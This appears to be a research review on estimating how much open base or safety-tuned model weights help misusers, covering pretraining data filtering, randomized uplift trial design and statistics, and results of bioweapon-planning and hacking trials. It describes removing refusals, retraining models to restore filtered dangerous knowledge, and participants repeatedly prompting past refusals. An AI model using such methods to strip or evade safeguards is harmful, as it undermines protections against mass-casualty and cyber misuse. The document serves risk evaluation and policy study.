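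A misuser starting from base weights would have to provide that training himself. He could teach a model to follow simple instructions fairly easily, but reproducing a leading developer's reinforcement learning would take many practice tasks and far more computing power than removing refusals. For long tasks with a 2026 model, base weights would therefore probably give him less capability than safety-tuned weights. Wang and colleagues used chat models from 2023, when post-training contributed much less to performance on long tasks, and their 240 requests did not test that performance.

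### What filtering takes out of base weights

When a developer filters dangerous material out of the pretraining text, both the base model and the safety-tuned model built from it miss that material in pretraining, so filtering can reduce the harm from both releases without much changing the difference in harm between them.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch, with and without filtering the training data. The models had no formal instruction tuning, although the last stage of training included some instruction-style text. The strictest filter discarded every document containing at least two terms from a list of 6,178 biological keywords, or about 8 percent of the pretraining documents.

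On WMDP's biology questions, excluding those that other models could answer without seeing the question, accuracy fell from 43 percent without filtering to 35 percent with it. In a harder version, where the model rated each possible answer without seeing the others, accuracy fell from 36 to 24 percent, about what guessing would give. Filtering lowered the average on general tests by only half a point.

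O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the knowledge by training the models on biology papers. The filtered models substantially resisted this for 10,000 training steps and about 300 million tokens (words or fragments of words). Earlier defenses, added after pretraining, had typically failed within a few hundred steps. The whole attack took about 17 hours on two processors, so a lack of computing power would not stop a determined misuser. O'Brien and colleagues think a lack of good training material might, because the dataset they used and its test questions cost more than $200,000 to create.

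They also tested a method that suppresses dangerous knowledge after pretraining. It worked well until they trained the model on ordinary Wikipedia text, which quickly undid the suppression. If a developer relies on such a method, publishing the untreated base weights exposes the knowledge, so the capability difference could be positive. The difference would be slight if a little retraining on harmless text restores the knowledge in the tuned version.

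Filtered models could still answer dangerous questions when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can find the passage can also read it, so the model would add little. But it could add more for a novice who can find a technical paper but not understand it.

The experiment used small models that were weaker than others of their size, and it tested them with multiple-choice questions, which are very different from laboratory work. In another disappointing result for filtering, OpenAI reported in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that using less biology data in pretraining had not pushed gpt-oss's biology scores below trend. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* reports that filtering has so far been able to durably remove knowledge of a whole scientific field, but not narrow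 topics or general tendencies such as toxicity. Filtering would not stop a base model from writing a phishing email, because that takes no rare knowledge.

Filtering looks weaker still in models trained on DNA. These models process genetic sequences rather than requests, so they have no refusals to remove, and their developers must rely more on filtering to prevent misuse. The developers of one such model, Evo 2, left viruses that infect eukaryotes (a group that includes plants and animals, including humans) out of its training data. Wei, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, tried to restore what was missing from the 7-billion-parameter version.

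Researchers retrained the model on some species of a viral genus and tested it on a species they had held back. After 50 training steps, which took less than an hour on a single processor, it predicted the unseen species' sequences about as well as it predicted harmless DNA of a kind in its original training data. Retraining helped much less when the model was tested on an unseen genus. In one viral family, 1,000 steps improved predictions for an unseen genus by about 20 percent, and in another, 2,000 steps brought no significant improvement.

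Wei and colleagues also checked how well Evo 2's scores for viral mutations correlated with laboratory measurements, where 1 would be a perfect match. Retraining the model for about 29 processor-hours raised the average correlation from 0.034 to 0.164, close to that of a protein model whose developers had not filtered out such viruses. Fitting a simple statistical model to Evo 2's internal activity, without retraining it, gave almost the same result, 0.159, which suggests that filtering had never fully removed the ability. Wei and colleagues judge the recovered ability too limited for anyone to exploit readily.

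## How a randomized uplift trial works

A randomized trial could measure how much more people achieve with base weights than without them, which none of these studies did. Researchers recruit a group of people, randomly assign which tools each person may use, give everyone the same task and compare the results. The people assigned the same set of tools form one arm of the trial.

### Choosing the participants

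Researchers can't recruit the terrorists or fraudsters they are worried about, so they study stand-ins and have to decide which traits matter. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological risk, includes advice from people who have run uplift studies, several of whom suggest recording each participant's education, scientific background and experience with AI. An AI company's employees may be poor stand-ins because they may have more technical skill than many attackers. Bonuses for reaching milestones can motivate participants to persist more like a real attacker would.

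In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models help novices with laboratory work. They admitted only people with at most two weeks of hands-on experience, which is a sensible way to represent a lone amateur. This restriction would suit a trial of base weights less well, because many novices would never get a base model to produce anything useful. Such a trial might find no uplift even if people who can program would gain a lot. Researchers could instead recruit people who have already run open models, or recruit both novices and programmers and analyze each group separately.

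### What random assignment removes

Suppose researchers simply compared people who had chosen to use a base model with people who had not. Y(1) is again a person's result with the model and Y(0) the same person's result without it. The difference between the two groups' averages would be

E[Y(1) | users] − E[Y(0) | non-users] = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | users] + (E[Y(0) | users] − E[Y(0) | non-users]).

The first term on the right is the uplift among users. The term in parentheses is how much better users would have done than non-users even without the model. It is probably positive, since people who download base models tend to be good with computers. Random assignment makes this term zero on average because only chance decides who gets the model. The groups are then alike on average, even in traits that nobody has measured.

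Chance can still put more of the skilled participants in one arm, especially in a small trial. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends measuring participants' expertise and skill with AI beforehand, then randomizing separately within groups of similar participants. Researchers must also keep staff from steering favored participants into one arm. Hong and colleagues had an independent statistician make the assignments using a public source of random numbers, and kept the list from the staff.

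Randomization makes the groups comparable only at assignment. Afterward, participants may quit, ignore the model, or use one they are not supposed to have. Randomization also doesn't make volunteers resemble criminals or a harmless laboratory exercise resemble an attack. If the control group has the wrong tools, even an accurate trial won't measure the uplift from releasing the weights.

### Four arms for the base-weights question

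A trial of a base model release needs at least four arms. S is again the chance of success, now averaged over everyone in an arm.

| Arm | What participants may use | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Existing tools | The web and the models people can already get | S(existing) |
| Tuned | Existing tools plus the new model's safety-tuned weights | S(tuned) |
| Base | Existing tools plus the new model's base weights | S(base) |
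| Refusal-removed | Existing tools plus a refusal-removed copy of the new model | S(free) |

Each difference between two arms answers a separate question.

| Difference | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| S(tuned) − S(existing) | How much uplift would publishing only the tuned version cause? |
| S(base) − S(existing) | How much uplift would publishing only the base version cause? |
| S(base) − S(tuned) | Would the base version help misusers more than the tuned version? |
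| S(free) − S(tuned) | How much does having to deal with the refusals hold people back? |
| S(base) − S(free) | Is the base version more useful than the tuned one without its refusals? |

These differences treat the two versions as alternatives. If a developer has already decided to publish the tuned version, researchers should give participants in the base arm both versions. The difference between that arm and the tuned arm is the uplift from adding the base weights, including any gain from combining the two.

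Participants in the tuned arm need the actual weights, suitable hardware and permission to remove the model's refusals. If they get only a chat window with the refusals intact, the trial will underestimate what the tuned release makes possible and overestimate what the base release adds. Participants in the base arm also need to be able to train their model further.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends giving every arm the same interface, apart from the AI itself. This is hard with a base model, because it does not hold a conversation. Some of the awkwardness of using one comes from the base weights themselves and belongs in the estimate. But researchers shouldn't give the tuned-model arm polished software and the base-model arm only a command line, since a misuser could run either model in good software.

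Many uplift studies give the control group only the web. Hong and colleagues blocked every language model they knew of on the control group's devices, including the AI summaries in search engines. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, also compared novices who had language models with novices who had only the internet. With such a control group, the result for a base model would be

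S(base) − S(web) = [S(base) − S(existing)] + [S(existing) − S(web)].

Only the first bracket depends on the new release. The second is the contribution of existing language models, which was 18 of the 23 points in the Danish fraud example. A trial with a web-only control therefore estimates the effect of language models in general.

A fifth arm with only web access can still be worth adding. If people with existing models do no better than people with only the web, the participants may lack the skill to use any model, or models may not help with the task. A finding that the new model adds nothing would then be weak evidence about what more skilled misusers could do with it.

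### Training, scoring and registration

People who don't know how to use a model may gain little from it. When a trial is meant to show the most that a model could do for someone, most of the experts *STREAM (ChemBio)* draws on would train the participants or choose people who already know such tools. Researchers should train the control group too, because if only the people with models attend the course, any useful subject knowledge they pick up there may be mistaken for uplift from the model. Hong and colleagues gave everyone a four-hour course with general examples before assigning them to groups. A course for a base-weights trial would also have to teach people to put sample answers in the prompt, which considerably raised base models' scores in Wang and colleagues' tests.

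Participants know whether they have a model. Those with one may try harder because they expect to do well, while those without one may get discouraged or work extra hard to prove they don't need it. Graders don't have to know who had a model. In Hong and colleagues' trial, couriers collected samples labeled only with codes and mixed those from the two arms before anyone assessed them. For written plans, researchers can remove identifying details, shuffle the order and check that independent graders agree. They could also give the tuned and refusal-removed arms identical software without telling participants which version of the model they had, though a refusal might reveal it.

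Before collecting data, researchers should publicly register one primary outcome and how they will analyze it. Otherwise they can try many analyses and report the most striking. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* gives the example of a study with 12 outcomes and 4 subgroups. That makes 48 tests, and at the usual 5 percent threshold, about two would show an effect even if the AI had none. A four-arm trial also has six pairs of arms to compare, so researchers should register which pair matters most for the release decision.

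Under the *CONSORT 2025 statement*, a checklist for reporting randomized trials, researchers should state where readers can find the registration, protocol and analysis plan. Readers can then see what changed from the plan. For example, Hong and colleagues lowered the success threshold for one task after the trial ended but before they knew which arm each participant was in. They disclosed the change and gave their reason.

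### Analysis by assignment or by adherence

Some participants will miss sessions, and some will never open the model. An analysis by assignment, usually called intention-to-treat, counts every participant in the arm that chance chose, whatever they did afterward. This keeps the arms comparable. An analysis by adherence counts only people who followed the rules, and it can bring back the bias that randomization removed, because people who persist differ from people who quit. If the weakest members of the control group give up, those who remain are abler than average, and the model looks less useful than it is. (*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* uses the same example but says that it inflates the effect, which gets the direction wrong.)

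The guidelines recommend analysis by assignment as the main result, with an estimate of the effect on people who comply as a check. If being assigned to an arm affects results only through use of the model, and nobody does the opposite of what they were told, this estimate is

effect of use = effect of assignment ÷ (share using the model in the treated arm − share using it in the control arm).

Suppose that assignment to the model raises the success rate by 10 percentage points, that 80 percent of the treatment group use the model, and that 10 percent of the control group use it anyway. The effect of using the model is then 10 ÷ (0.8 − 0.1), or about 14 percentage points.

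Hong and colleagues analyzed all 153 people they had randomized, counting those who left early as failures, and separately analyzed the 128 who had attended nearly every session. Both results are useful for a release decision. The first estimates the effect of being given access, which resembles publishing weights, since most people who could use the weights will ignore them. The second estimates the effect of use, which is probably closer to the uplift for a serious misuser, who is less likely than a volunteer to lose interest after a week.

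### How many people a trial needs

Statistical power is the chance that a trial detects an effect of a given size if it exists. Researchers commonly aim for 80 percent power with a two-sided 5 percent test. Such a test declares a difference when one at least as large, in either direction, would turn up less than 5 percent of the time if the tools made no difference. If p₀ is the success rate without the model and p₁ the rate with it, each arm needs about

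n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] ÷ (p₁ − p₀)²

people. The 1.96 comes from the 5 percent threshold and the 0.84 from the 80 percent power. To detect a rise from 20 to 40 percent, the trial needs

7.84 × (0.16 + 0.24) ÷ 0.04 ≈ 80 people per arm.

To detect a rise from 5 to 10 percent, it needs

7.84 × (0.0475 + 0.09) ÷ 0.0025 ≈ 430 people per arm.

The model doubles the success rate in both cases, but the second trial has to be more than five times as large. The formula divides by the square of the difference in percentage points, so small differences require very large trials. In the Danish example, the base model gives a 35 percent chance of success throughout.

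| Control group's tools | Success rate without the base model | People needed per arm |
|---|---|---|
| Web search and translation software only | 12% | 50 |
| The same, plus closed models with working safeguards | 18% | 100 |
| The same, plus existing open models | 30% | 1,370 |
| The same, plus the new model in safety-tuned form | 34% | 35,000 |

A trial whose control group has only web access is affordable, but it doesn't isolate the effect of releasing the base weights. No laboratory could run a trial that would detect the one-point difference between a base model and its tuned version. A realistic trial could show that the difference is large, or set an upper limit on it.

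Researchers also have to guess the success rates in advance. Hong and colleagues planned for 19 percent success in the control group and 40 percent in the group with models, which required about 75 people per arm under their somewhat different test. Fewer than 7 percent succeeded in either arm, so the trial had far less power than they intended. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) points out that if a task is so easy that most of the control group can finish it, a trial won't find uplift even when it exists. Running a pilot study first makes both problems less likely.

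*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* sets a stricter threshold of 0.5 percent for new claims about AI's effects, on the grounds that early false findings set bad precedents. The two trials above would need about 130 and 730 people per arm to meet it. At a given size, a trial misses more real effects under the stricter threshold. With 80 people per arm, the chance of detecting a rise from 20 to 40 percent falls from 80 percent to about 50 percent. For a release that nobody can reverse, overlooking real uplift may be a worse mistake than reporting a false finding, so a developer should not be reassured by a result that fails to meet the stricter threshold.

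### Why a non-significant result is not evidence of no effect

Suppose a trial has 40 people per arm, and 8 succeed without the new model and 12 with it. The success rate is 10 points higher with the model, but the 95 percent confidence interval, which is roughly the range of true effects compatible with the data, runs from −9 to +29 points. Because the interval includes zero, the result is not statistically significant. The model may have made people slightly worse at the task, or it may have raised their success rate from 20 to nearly 50 percent, so a developer would be wrong to report "no uplift".

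In *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*, Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026) call this one of the most widespread misinterpretations in the scientific literature. *Evaluating rural health outcomes* describes an earlier review of 88 research reports that investigated or claimed equivalence, meaning that two treatments worked about equally well. In 67 percent of them, the claim rested on a non-significant test for a difference. Only 23 percent used a suitable test with a margin set in advance.

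An equivalence test puts the burden of proof on the claim that an effect is negligible. The researchers first choose a margin, the largest effect they would consider too small to matter. They then assume that the true effect lies outside the margin and check whether the data contradict this. They usually run two tests, each at the 5 percent level, one to reject an effect above the upper limit and one to reject an effect below the lower limit. Both tests reject exactly when the 90 percent confidence interval lies entirely inside the margin.

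With a margin of 5 points either way, three invented trials come out as follows.

| People per arm | Success without and with the model | 90% interval for the difference | Significant difference? | Within the margin? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 20% and 30% | −6 to +26 points | No | Not shown |
| 2,000 | 20% and 21% | −1 to +3 points | No | Yes |
| 10,000 | 20% and 22% | +1 to +3 points | Yes | Yes |

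The trials with 40 and 2,000 people per arm both give a non-significant result, but only the larger one rules out an uplift of 5 points or more. The trial with 10,000 people per arm detects an uplift and shows that it is smaller than the 5-point margin.

A release decision depends mainly on the upper limit on uplift, since there is no reason to withhold a model because it makes misusers less successful. Lakens (2017) notes in *Equivalence Tests* that researchers can test that limit alone. If 20 percent of participants succeed in each arm, a trial needs about 790 people per arm for an 80 percent chance of ruling out an uplift of 5 percentage points. Ruling out an uplift of 1 point takes about 25 times as many people.

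The margin should depend on the harm at stake. If 10,000 people attempt a fraud, each extra percentage point in the success rate means 100 more successes, and for an attack that could kill thousands, even one point might be too much. Lakens suggests that researchers with no other basis for a margin use the smallest effect they have the resources to detect. That may be workable in psychology, but it is a poor rule for a release decision, because a developer with a small trial would get a wide margin and could then dismiss a large uplift as negligible.

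Careless work also makes a model look safer in an equivalence trial. If participants barely use the model, or the control group gets access to it, the groups' results become more similar. This makes uplift harder to detect in a trial designed to find it, but makes equivalence easier to show. Researchers who claim that a release adds little should therefore report the effect among people who used the model as well as the comparison of the groups as assigned.

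### What practitioners have learned

Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 people who had run uplift studies or were running them in mid-2025. Most worked at universities or independent research institutions, and only one worked for an AI company. They discussed 16 studies, seven of which dealt with worst-case misuse. The median study had 110 participants. A trial of that size, split evenly between two arms, can detect a rise in the success rate from 20 to about 44 percent, but not a much smaller rise.

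Models can change during a study. One interviewee noticed that a closed model had begun to refuse more requests, but could no longer get the earlier version. According to Paskov and colleagues, an update that reaches everyone at once may leave the comparison fair, but the trial then measures the effect of a changing system. An update that reaches only some participants can bias the result. The interviewees want providers to label versions clearly and guarantee access to a fixed version until a study ends. Open weights largely solve this problem for the model under test, because researchers can keep the files. But closed models among the existing tools can still change, and if they improve during the trial, the uplift from the base weights could shrink.

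The baseline also differs between studies. Some researchers give the control group basic web search, while others provide human experts or other software, so the results are hard to compare. *STREAM (ChemBio)* adds that AI now shapes search results and much of the text online, so even an "internet-only" group is difficult to arrange. The interviewees recommend stating exactly which tools the control group has and agreeing on standard sets of tools for common settings. In a base-weights trial, researchers would provide a dated list of the open and closed models in the existing-tools arm. That list would still go out of date, and one interviewee pointed out that rerunning a human trial on a newer model requires recruiting new people.

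Skill with AI varies between participants and changes over time. An interviewee from an AI company expected little uplift for someone who had never used generative AI, but thought the same person might succeed after six months of learning about it. Zhang and colleagues found that models working alone often beat novices who had the models' help, which suggests that the novices were not making full use of the models. Researchers can measure skill before assignment, train everyone, or adjust for skill in the analysis. These steps help measure how well people use a model now. Another interviewee noted that safety researchers often want to know how well people will use it after several years of practice. That is the more important question for base weights, because nobody can withdraw them once people have learned to use them well.

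Participants also share information or break the rules. A patient in a drug trial usually can't get the drug elsewhere, but a member of an internet-only group can open a chatbot at home. In Hong and colleagues' trial, 4 of the 76 people in the control group admitted to occasionally using AI. If a model doubles success from 20 to 40 percent and a tenth of the control group secretly use it, the control group's success rate rises to 22 percent. The measured uplift falls from 20 points to 18, and the trial needs about 100 people per arm instead of 80.

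The interviewees suggested giving participants restricted laptops, blocking websites, keeping the groups apart, and letting people admit to cheating afterward without penalty. Bonuses make participants try as hard as a real attacker might, but also give the control group a reason to cheat. If a developer tests its base weights before release, participants can't download the new model at home, though they can still pass its answers to one another.

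When participants are bound to talk to each other, researchers can assign whole groups to an arm instead of individuals. This takes more participants, because members of a group tend to get similar results. According to *Methods for sample size determination in cluster randomized trials*, the usual adjustment is to multiply the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of people in a group and ρ measures how similar their results are. With groups of ten and a ρ of 0.05, the trial needs 45 percent more people.

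## Trials on planning, knowledge and hacking tasks

Since 2023, researchers have run several trials comparing people who have a language model with people who have only the web. Most of the tasks involve writing something, such as an attack plan or the answer to a biology question, because researchers can't let volunteers carry out a biological attack. Hacking is easier to test, since people can break into practice computers without harming anyone. None of the trials described here gave participants a base model, so they provide only indirect evidence about the effects of releasing one.

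### Early trials of attack planning

*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) describes a RAND trial in which teams of researchers played groups planning a biological attack. In each of four scenarios, one team had only the web, one had the web and a chatbot that RAND calls LLM A, and one had the web and a different chatbot, LLM B. Each of the 12 teams had three members, who could each spend up to 80 hours on the plan over seven weeks. The chatbots dated from the summer of 2023.

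Four biologists and four security specialists rated the plans from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless). From a plan's biology score B and its operations score O, RAND calculated

viability = √(B × O).

A good operations score can't fully make up for a bad biology score under this formula. One plan that scored 1.25 for biology and 4.50 for operations got a viability of 2.37, below the ordinary average of 2.88.

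Teams with a chatbot averaged 3.30 points and teams with only the web averaged 3.52, a difference of −0.22. If the chatbots had no effect, a gap at least this large would occur about 64 percent of the time (p = 0.64). The individual team scores imply a 95 percent confidence interval of about −1.2 to +0.8 points, so the data are compatible with a gain of more than a fifth over the web-only average.

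This result comes from only 12 of RAND's 15 teams. The other three all had a chatbot and worked on the same scenario. Two of them knew little about biology or language models and scored 1.25 and 2.12. The third, made up of people skilled at getting around refusals, scored 5.24, the highest of all 15. Its score is somewhat inflated, because its plan did not go through a group discussion that lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average. RAND attributes the team's success in biology to careful reading of scientific papers rather than to the chatbot. Differences between teams were evidently far larger than 0.22 points, and with only four web-only teams, RAND had little chance of isolating what the chatbots contributed.

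Refusals also make the trial's results hard to interpret. LLM A declined to answer many detailed questions, and its users went back to Google. LLM B answered more readily, but one team sometimes needed four or five attempts to get an answer, and others spent time checking its answers. The trial can't establish RAND's conclusion that planning such an attack was beyond the models' capabilities, because a model that is unable to help and one that refuses to help produce similar results. Someone using base weights, or weights with refusals removed, would not have faced LLM A's refusals.

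OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a trial with individuals instead of teams. OpenAI recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. Everyone could use the web, and OpenAI randomly gave half of each group GPT-4 as well. Participants had up to five hours for five research tasks, one for each stage of creating a biological threat. Graders who didn't know which participants had GPT-4 scored the answers out of 10.

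GPT-4 raised average accuracy by 0.88 points for the experts and 0.25 for the students. It raised completeness by 0.82 points for the experts and 0.41 for the students. The experts seem to have gained more, but OpenAI gave them a research version that answered dangerous questions directly, while the students had the standard version. About 10 percent of the students' conversations contained a refusal or a technical error, compared with about 1 percent of the experts'. The experts' larger gain could therefore come from their knowledge, from fewer refusals, or from both. OpenAI could have measured how much refusals held people back by randomly assigning both versions within each group, but it restricted the research version to vetted experts for security reasons.

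### The dispute over OpenAI's correction

None of these gains was statistically significant after OpenAI applied a Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. Five measures, five tasks and two groups make 50 comparisons. Correcting for all of them lowers the threshold from 5 percent to

5% ÷ 50 = 0.1%.

With 25 people per arm, a one-sided test like OpenAI's and a 5 percent significance threshold, a trial has an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of about 0.7 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's scores vary). With a 0.1 percent threshold, the difference has to be about 1.1 standard deviations, a very large effect, for the trial to have the same chance of detecting it.

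OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that the difference in total accuracy would have been statistically significant if it had tested only that measure and made no correction for multiple comparisons. Omitting the correction would have been justified if OpenAI had registered total accuracy in advance as its one main outcome, but not if it chose that measure afterward.

Still, the Bonferroni correction is probably too strict here, because accuracy and completeness are likely to rise and fall together, so the 50 tests are not independent. Testing each task separately also doesn't take into account that GPT-4 improved accuracy on almost every task in both groups. OpenAI cautions against relying on significance alone, and summarized the result as "at most a mild uplift". The experts probably gained something over using the web alone, but the trial was too small to show how much.

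### Hacking with a chatbot and with an agent

Meta tested how much Llama 3 405B, whose weights it published in July 2024, helped 62 of its employees attack practice systems (Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2024, *CYBERSECEVAL 3*). Half were specialists in attacking computer systems, and the rest had technical jobs outside security. Each person spent an hour attacking one system with only search engines to help, then an hour attacking another of similar difficulty with Llama. Meta counted how many phases of the attack each person finished, from scouting the network to gaining full control.

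With Llama, the non-specialists finished 22 percent more phases and took about nine minutes less per phase. The specialists finished 6 percent fewer phases and were less than two minutes faster on each. Neither difference in phases completed was statistically significant, and Wan and colleagues give no confidence intervals.

Llama always came in the second hour, so Meta could not separate its effect from the effect of going second. Let u be the uplift from Llama, and let o be how much people's results would have changed from the first hour to the second without it. Meta measured

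u + o.

The practice people got in the first hour would make o positive, while tiredness would make it negative. Wan and colleagues acknowledge the practice effect, and add that some people may have been in a hurry because the second session ran into their meetings. Meta could have dealt with this by having half the participants use Llama in the first hour. For them, the difference between working with and without Llama would have been u − o, and averaging the two halves gives

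[(u + o) + (u − o)] ÷ 2 = u.

This works as long as people don't learn something from Llama in the first hour that helps them in the second. As it stands, the specialists' 6 percent decline could hide a small gain.

*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger trial that RAND ran for the UK AI Security Institute between September 2025 and January 2026. RAND randomly assigned 157 people to attempt three simulated attacks with or without AI. The AI group used closed models, including OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. On the easiest attack, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among people with more technical skill, but the effects on completion were generally not significant. Almost everyone failed the harder attacks, with or without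 AI, so the trial had little chance of detecting a benefit on them.

Novices gained most on the first questions of an attack. Aguirre and colleagues think AI gave them basic skills, or the motivation to keep going, more than it improved their work at every stage. Novices who finished a challenge were 2.2 times as fast with AI, and more technical people were 1.4 times as fast, but these differences were not significant either. Comparing only those who finished also undoes some of the randomization. If AI helps weaker people finish, their slow times are included in the AI group's average, while equally weak people in the control group don't finish and are left out.

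Half of the participants with access to AI encountered refusals, and 40 percent of those participants needed three or more follow-up requests. Releasing base model weights would remove that obstacle but would not necessarily make novices faster, because they would have to learn how to prompt the model.

The findings went out of date within months. In April 2026, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues gave the same challenges to two newer Anthropic models running in Claude Code, a program that lets a model run commands on a computer and respond to the results (*AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, 2026). The models solved every challenge in under an hour each, for less than $20 in total. The researchers put no meaningful security knowledge into their prompts and mostly stepped in only when a process got stuck. This was not a randomized comparison, but people in the earlier trial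 had up to eight hours and almost never solved the harder challenges, so chance is not a plausible explanation for the difference.

Testing a model through a chat window can thus badly underestimate what someone could do by running it as an agent. Anyone can connect an open-weight model to a program like Claude Code, which Meta's employees could not do with Llama. But a base model would probably need further training to repeat this performance.

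### Larger effects in biology

Trials with newer models have found larger gains over using the web alone in planning and answering questions. Anthropic ran a planning trial before releasing Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 in May 2025. Zhang and colleagues say it tested how much the models help novices acquire biological weapons, and report that the result contributed to Anthropic's decision to put stricter safeguards on Opus 4. The group using Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high as the control group and the group using Sonnet 4 scored 1.70 times as high, according to *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), which lists 8 to 10 people per condition and no significance test.

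Ratios from groups this small are very uncertain. If ten people without a model average 20 points out of 100, ten people with one average 50, and the standard deviation is 20 points in both groups, the ratio is 2.5, but its 95 percent confidence interval is roughly 1.3 to 4.9. The comparison between the two models is even less certain. If Anthropic measured both against the same control group, people with Opus 4 scored about 2.53 ÷ 1.70 ≈ 1.5 times as high as people with Sonnet 4. This ratio is more relevant to a release decision because it compares one model with another rather than with the web.

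In its 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model with restricted access, Anthropic reports a trial of 33 biologists with doctorates. Plans written with the model earned 64 percent of the available points, compared with 37 percent for plans written with only the web. The difference was statistically significant, but graders judged none of the plans fully workable.

The ratio here is 64 ÷ 37 ≈ 1.7, lower than for Opus 4 a year earlier. This doesn't mean that the newer model helps people less, because with a control score of 37 percent, even perfect plans would give a ratio of 100 ÷ 37 ≈ 2.7. Ratios from trials with different participants and tasks are not comparable, so a developer should also report the scores in each arm.

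Zhang and colleagues measured knowledge and problem-solving instead of planning. Their 57 novices took eight sets of tests, and those with language models were "4.16× more accurate", with a 95 percent interval of 2.63 to 6.87. That figure is a ratio of odds, not of success rates. Accuracy rose from about 5 percent to a little over 17 percent, so novices with models answered correctly about three and a half times as often. At 5 percent accuracy, the odds are 0.05 ÷ 0.95 ≈ 0.053. Multiplying these odds by the two ends of the interval and converting back gives an accuracy of 12 to 27 percent with models.

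The effect is large, but the trial was only partly random. Ten participants without science backgrounds took the six written and multiple-choice tests, switching between working with and without models in a fixed pattern. Comparing each person's results under both conditions balances out differences in ability. But participants could tell which condition came next, and anything they learned with a model might have helped them later without one. The results on these six tests also depend on just ten people, however many questions they answered. The other 47 participants had technical backgrounds and worked on longer coding and design problems, usually one each, with random assignment.

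The models did not help on one of those longer problems, a virology design task. People without models scored 58 percent and people with them 53 percent, which is not a significant difference. Everyone had received the key scientific paper in advance, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that this removed the models' advantage in finding information. The task's instructions also left out a section that the scoring guide required.

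Novices with models beat experts on three of the four tests for which Zhang and colleagues had expert scores. But the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the novices could spend an hour and a half on many questions. On a molecular biology test, the best model working alone scored 49 percent, while novices with models scored 25 percent.

About 90 percent of the novices with models gave no sign of trouble with safeguards. They had much less trouble than people in RAND's hacking trial, perhaps because a test question about virology looks less like a request for a weapon.

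### Writing a plan and revising one

Gupta and colleagues, most of them at Amazon, ran by far the largest of these trials. They reported 527 participants, though their listed group sizes add up to 531. The participants, most of whom had some education in the relevant science but no degree in it, planned chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. The researchers used an unreleased frontier model and formed three groups for each kind of attack.

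| Group | Day 1 | Day 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | Write a plan with web search | Revise it with the model |
| B | Write a plan with web search | None |
| C | Write a plan with the model | None |

The researchers estimated uplift in writing by comparing group C's plans with the first-day plans of groups A and B, and uplift in revising by comparing group A's plans before and after the second day. Specialists who didn't know which plans came from people with access to the model scored each plan for accuracy, completeness and chance of success.

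Gupta and colleagues called an uplift "material" only if the same measure improved in both writing and revising plans, by at least 10 percent of its scale and significantly after correction for multiple tests. Only the radiological plans met this standard, with the clearest gains in the technical quality of plans people wrote from scratch. Chemical plans improved in some operational respects when people revised them, but not technically. The biological and nuclear plans showed no material uplift. In at least one of the four domains, the model had significant effects on both writing and revising, but in opposite directions.

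The estimates for revising have the same weakness as Meta's hacking trial. Group A had four more hours to work on its plans, and nobody revised a plan without the model, so

measured gain from revising = uplift from the model + gain from extra time.

Gupta and colleagues could have separated the two by bringing group B back to revise its plans with web search alone.

This flaw makes uplift look larger, but the rule for material uplift can hide real uplift. Suppose the model's true effect is exactly 10 percent of the scale, both for writing and for revising. Each estimate would fall below 10 percent about half the time. If the two estimates were independent, at least one would fall short about three times in four, and the researchers would report no material uplift. The trial also has less statistical power because the researchers split the participants by type of attack. With about 45 people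 writing biological plans with the model and 90 without, they had an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of about half a standard deviation, and less after the correction. The finding for biology is therefore consistent with a moderate uplift.

After the trial, the developer trained the model against giving the kinds of help that had caused concern and updated its content filter. In a second round of tests, the model no longer exceeded the thresholds. This is good evidence that the safeguards worked for a closed model, but it would be much weaker evidence for open weights, because people intent on misuse can run the model without the filter and retrain it.

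### What the trials compared

| Trial | Participants | Model | Result with the model (95% interval where known) | Main flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouton and colleagues | 12 teams of three | Two unnamed chatbots that refused some requests | −0.22 on a 9-point scale (−1.2 to +0.8) | Very few teams, of uneven skill |
| OpenAI, experts | 50 biologists | GPT-4 without refusals | +0.88 out of 10 for accuracy | 25 people per arm |
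| OpenAI, students | 50 students | Standard GPT-4 | +0.25 out of 10 for accuracy | 25 people per arm, and a different model from the experts' |
| Wan and colleagues | 62 Meta employees | Llama 3 405B | Non-specialists 22% more phases, specialists 6% fewer | Llama always came second |
| Anthropic, 2025 | 8 to 10 per condition | Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 | 2.53 and 1.70 times the control score | Very few people |
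| Anthropic, 2026 | 33 biologists | Claude Mythos Preview | 64% of points, against 37% | Few people, and plans only |
| Aguirre and colleagues | 157, novice to technical | Several closed models with refusals | +18 points for novices and +5 for technical people on the easiest attack | Harder attacks defeated almost everyone |
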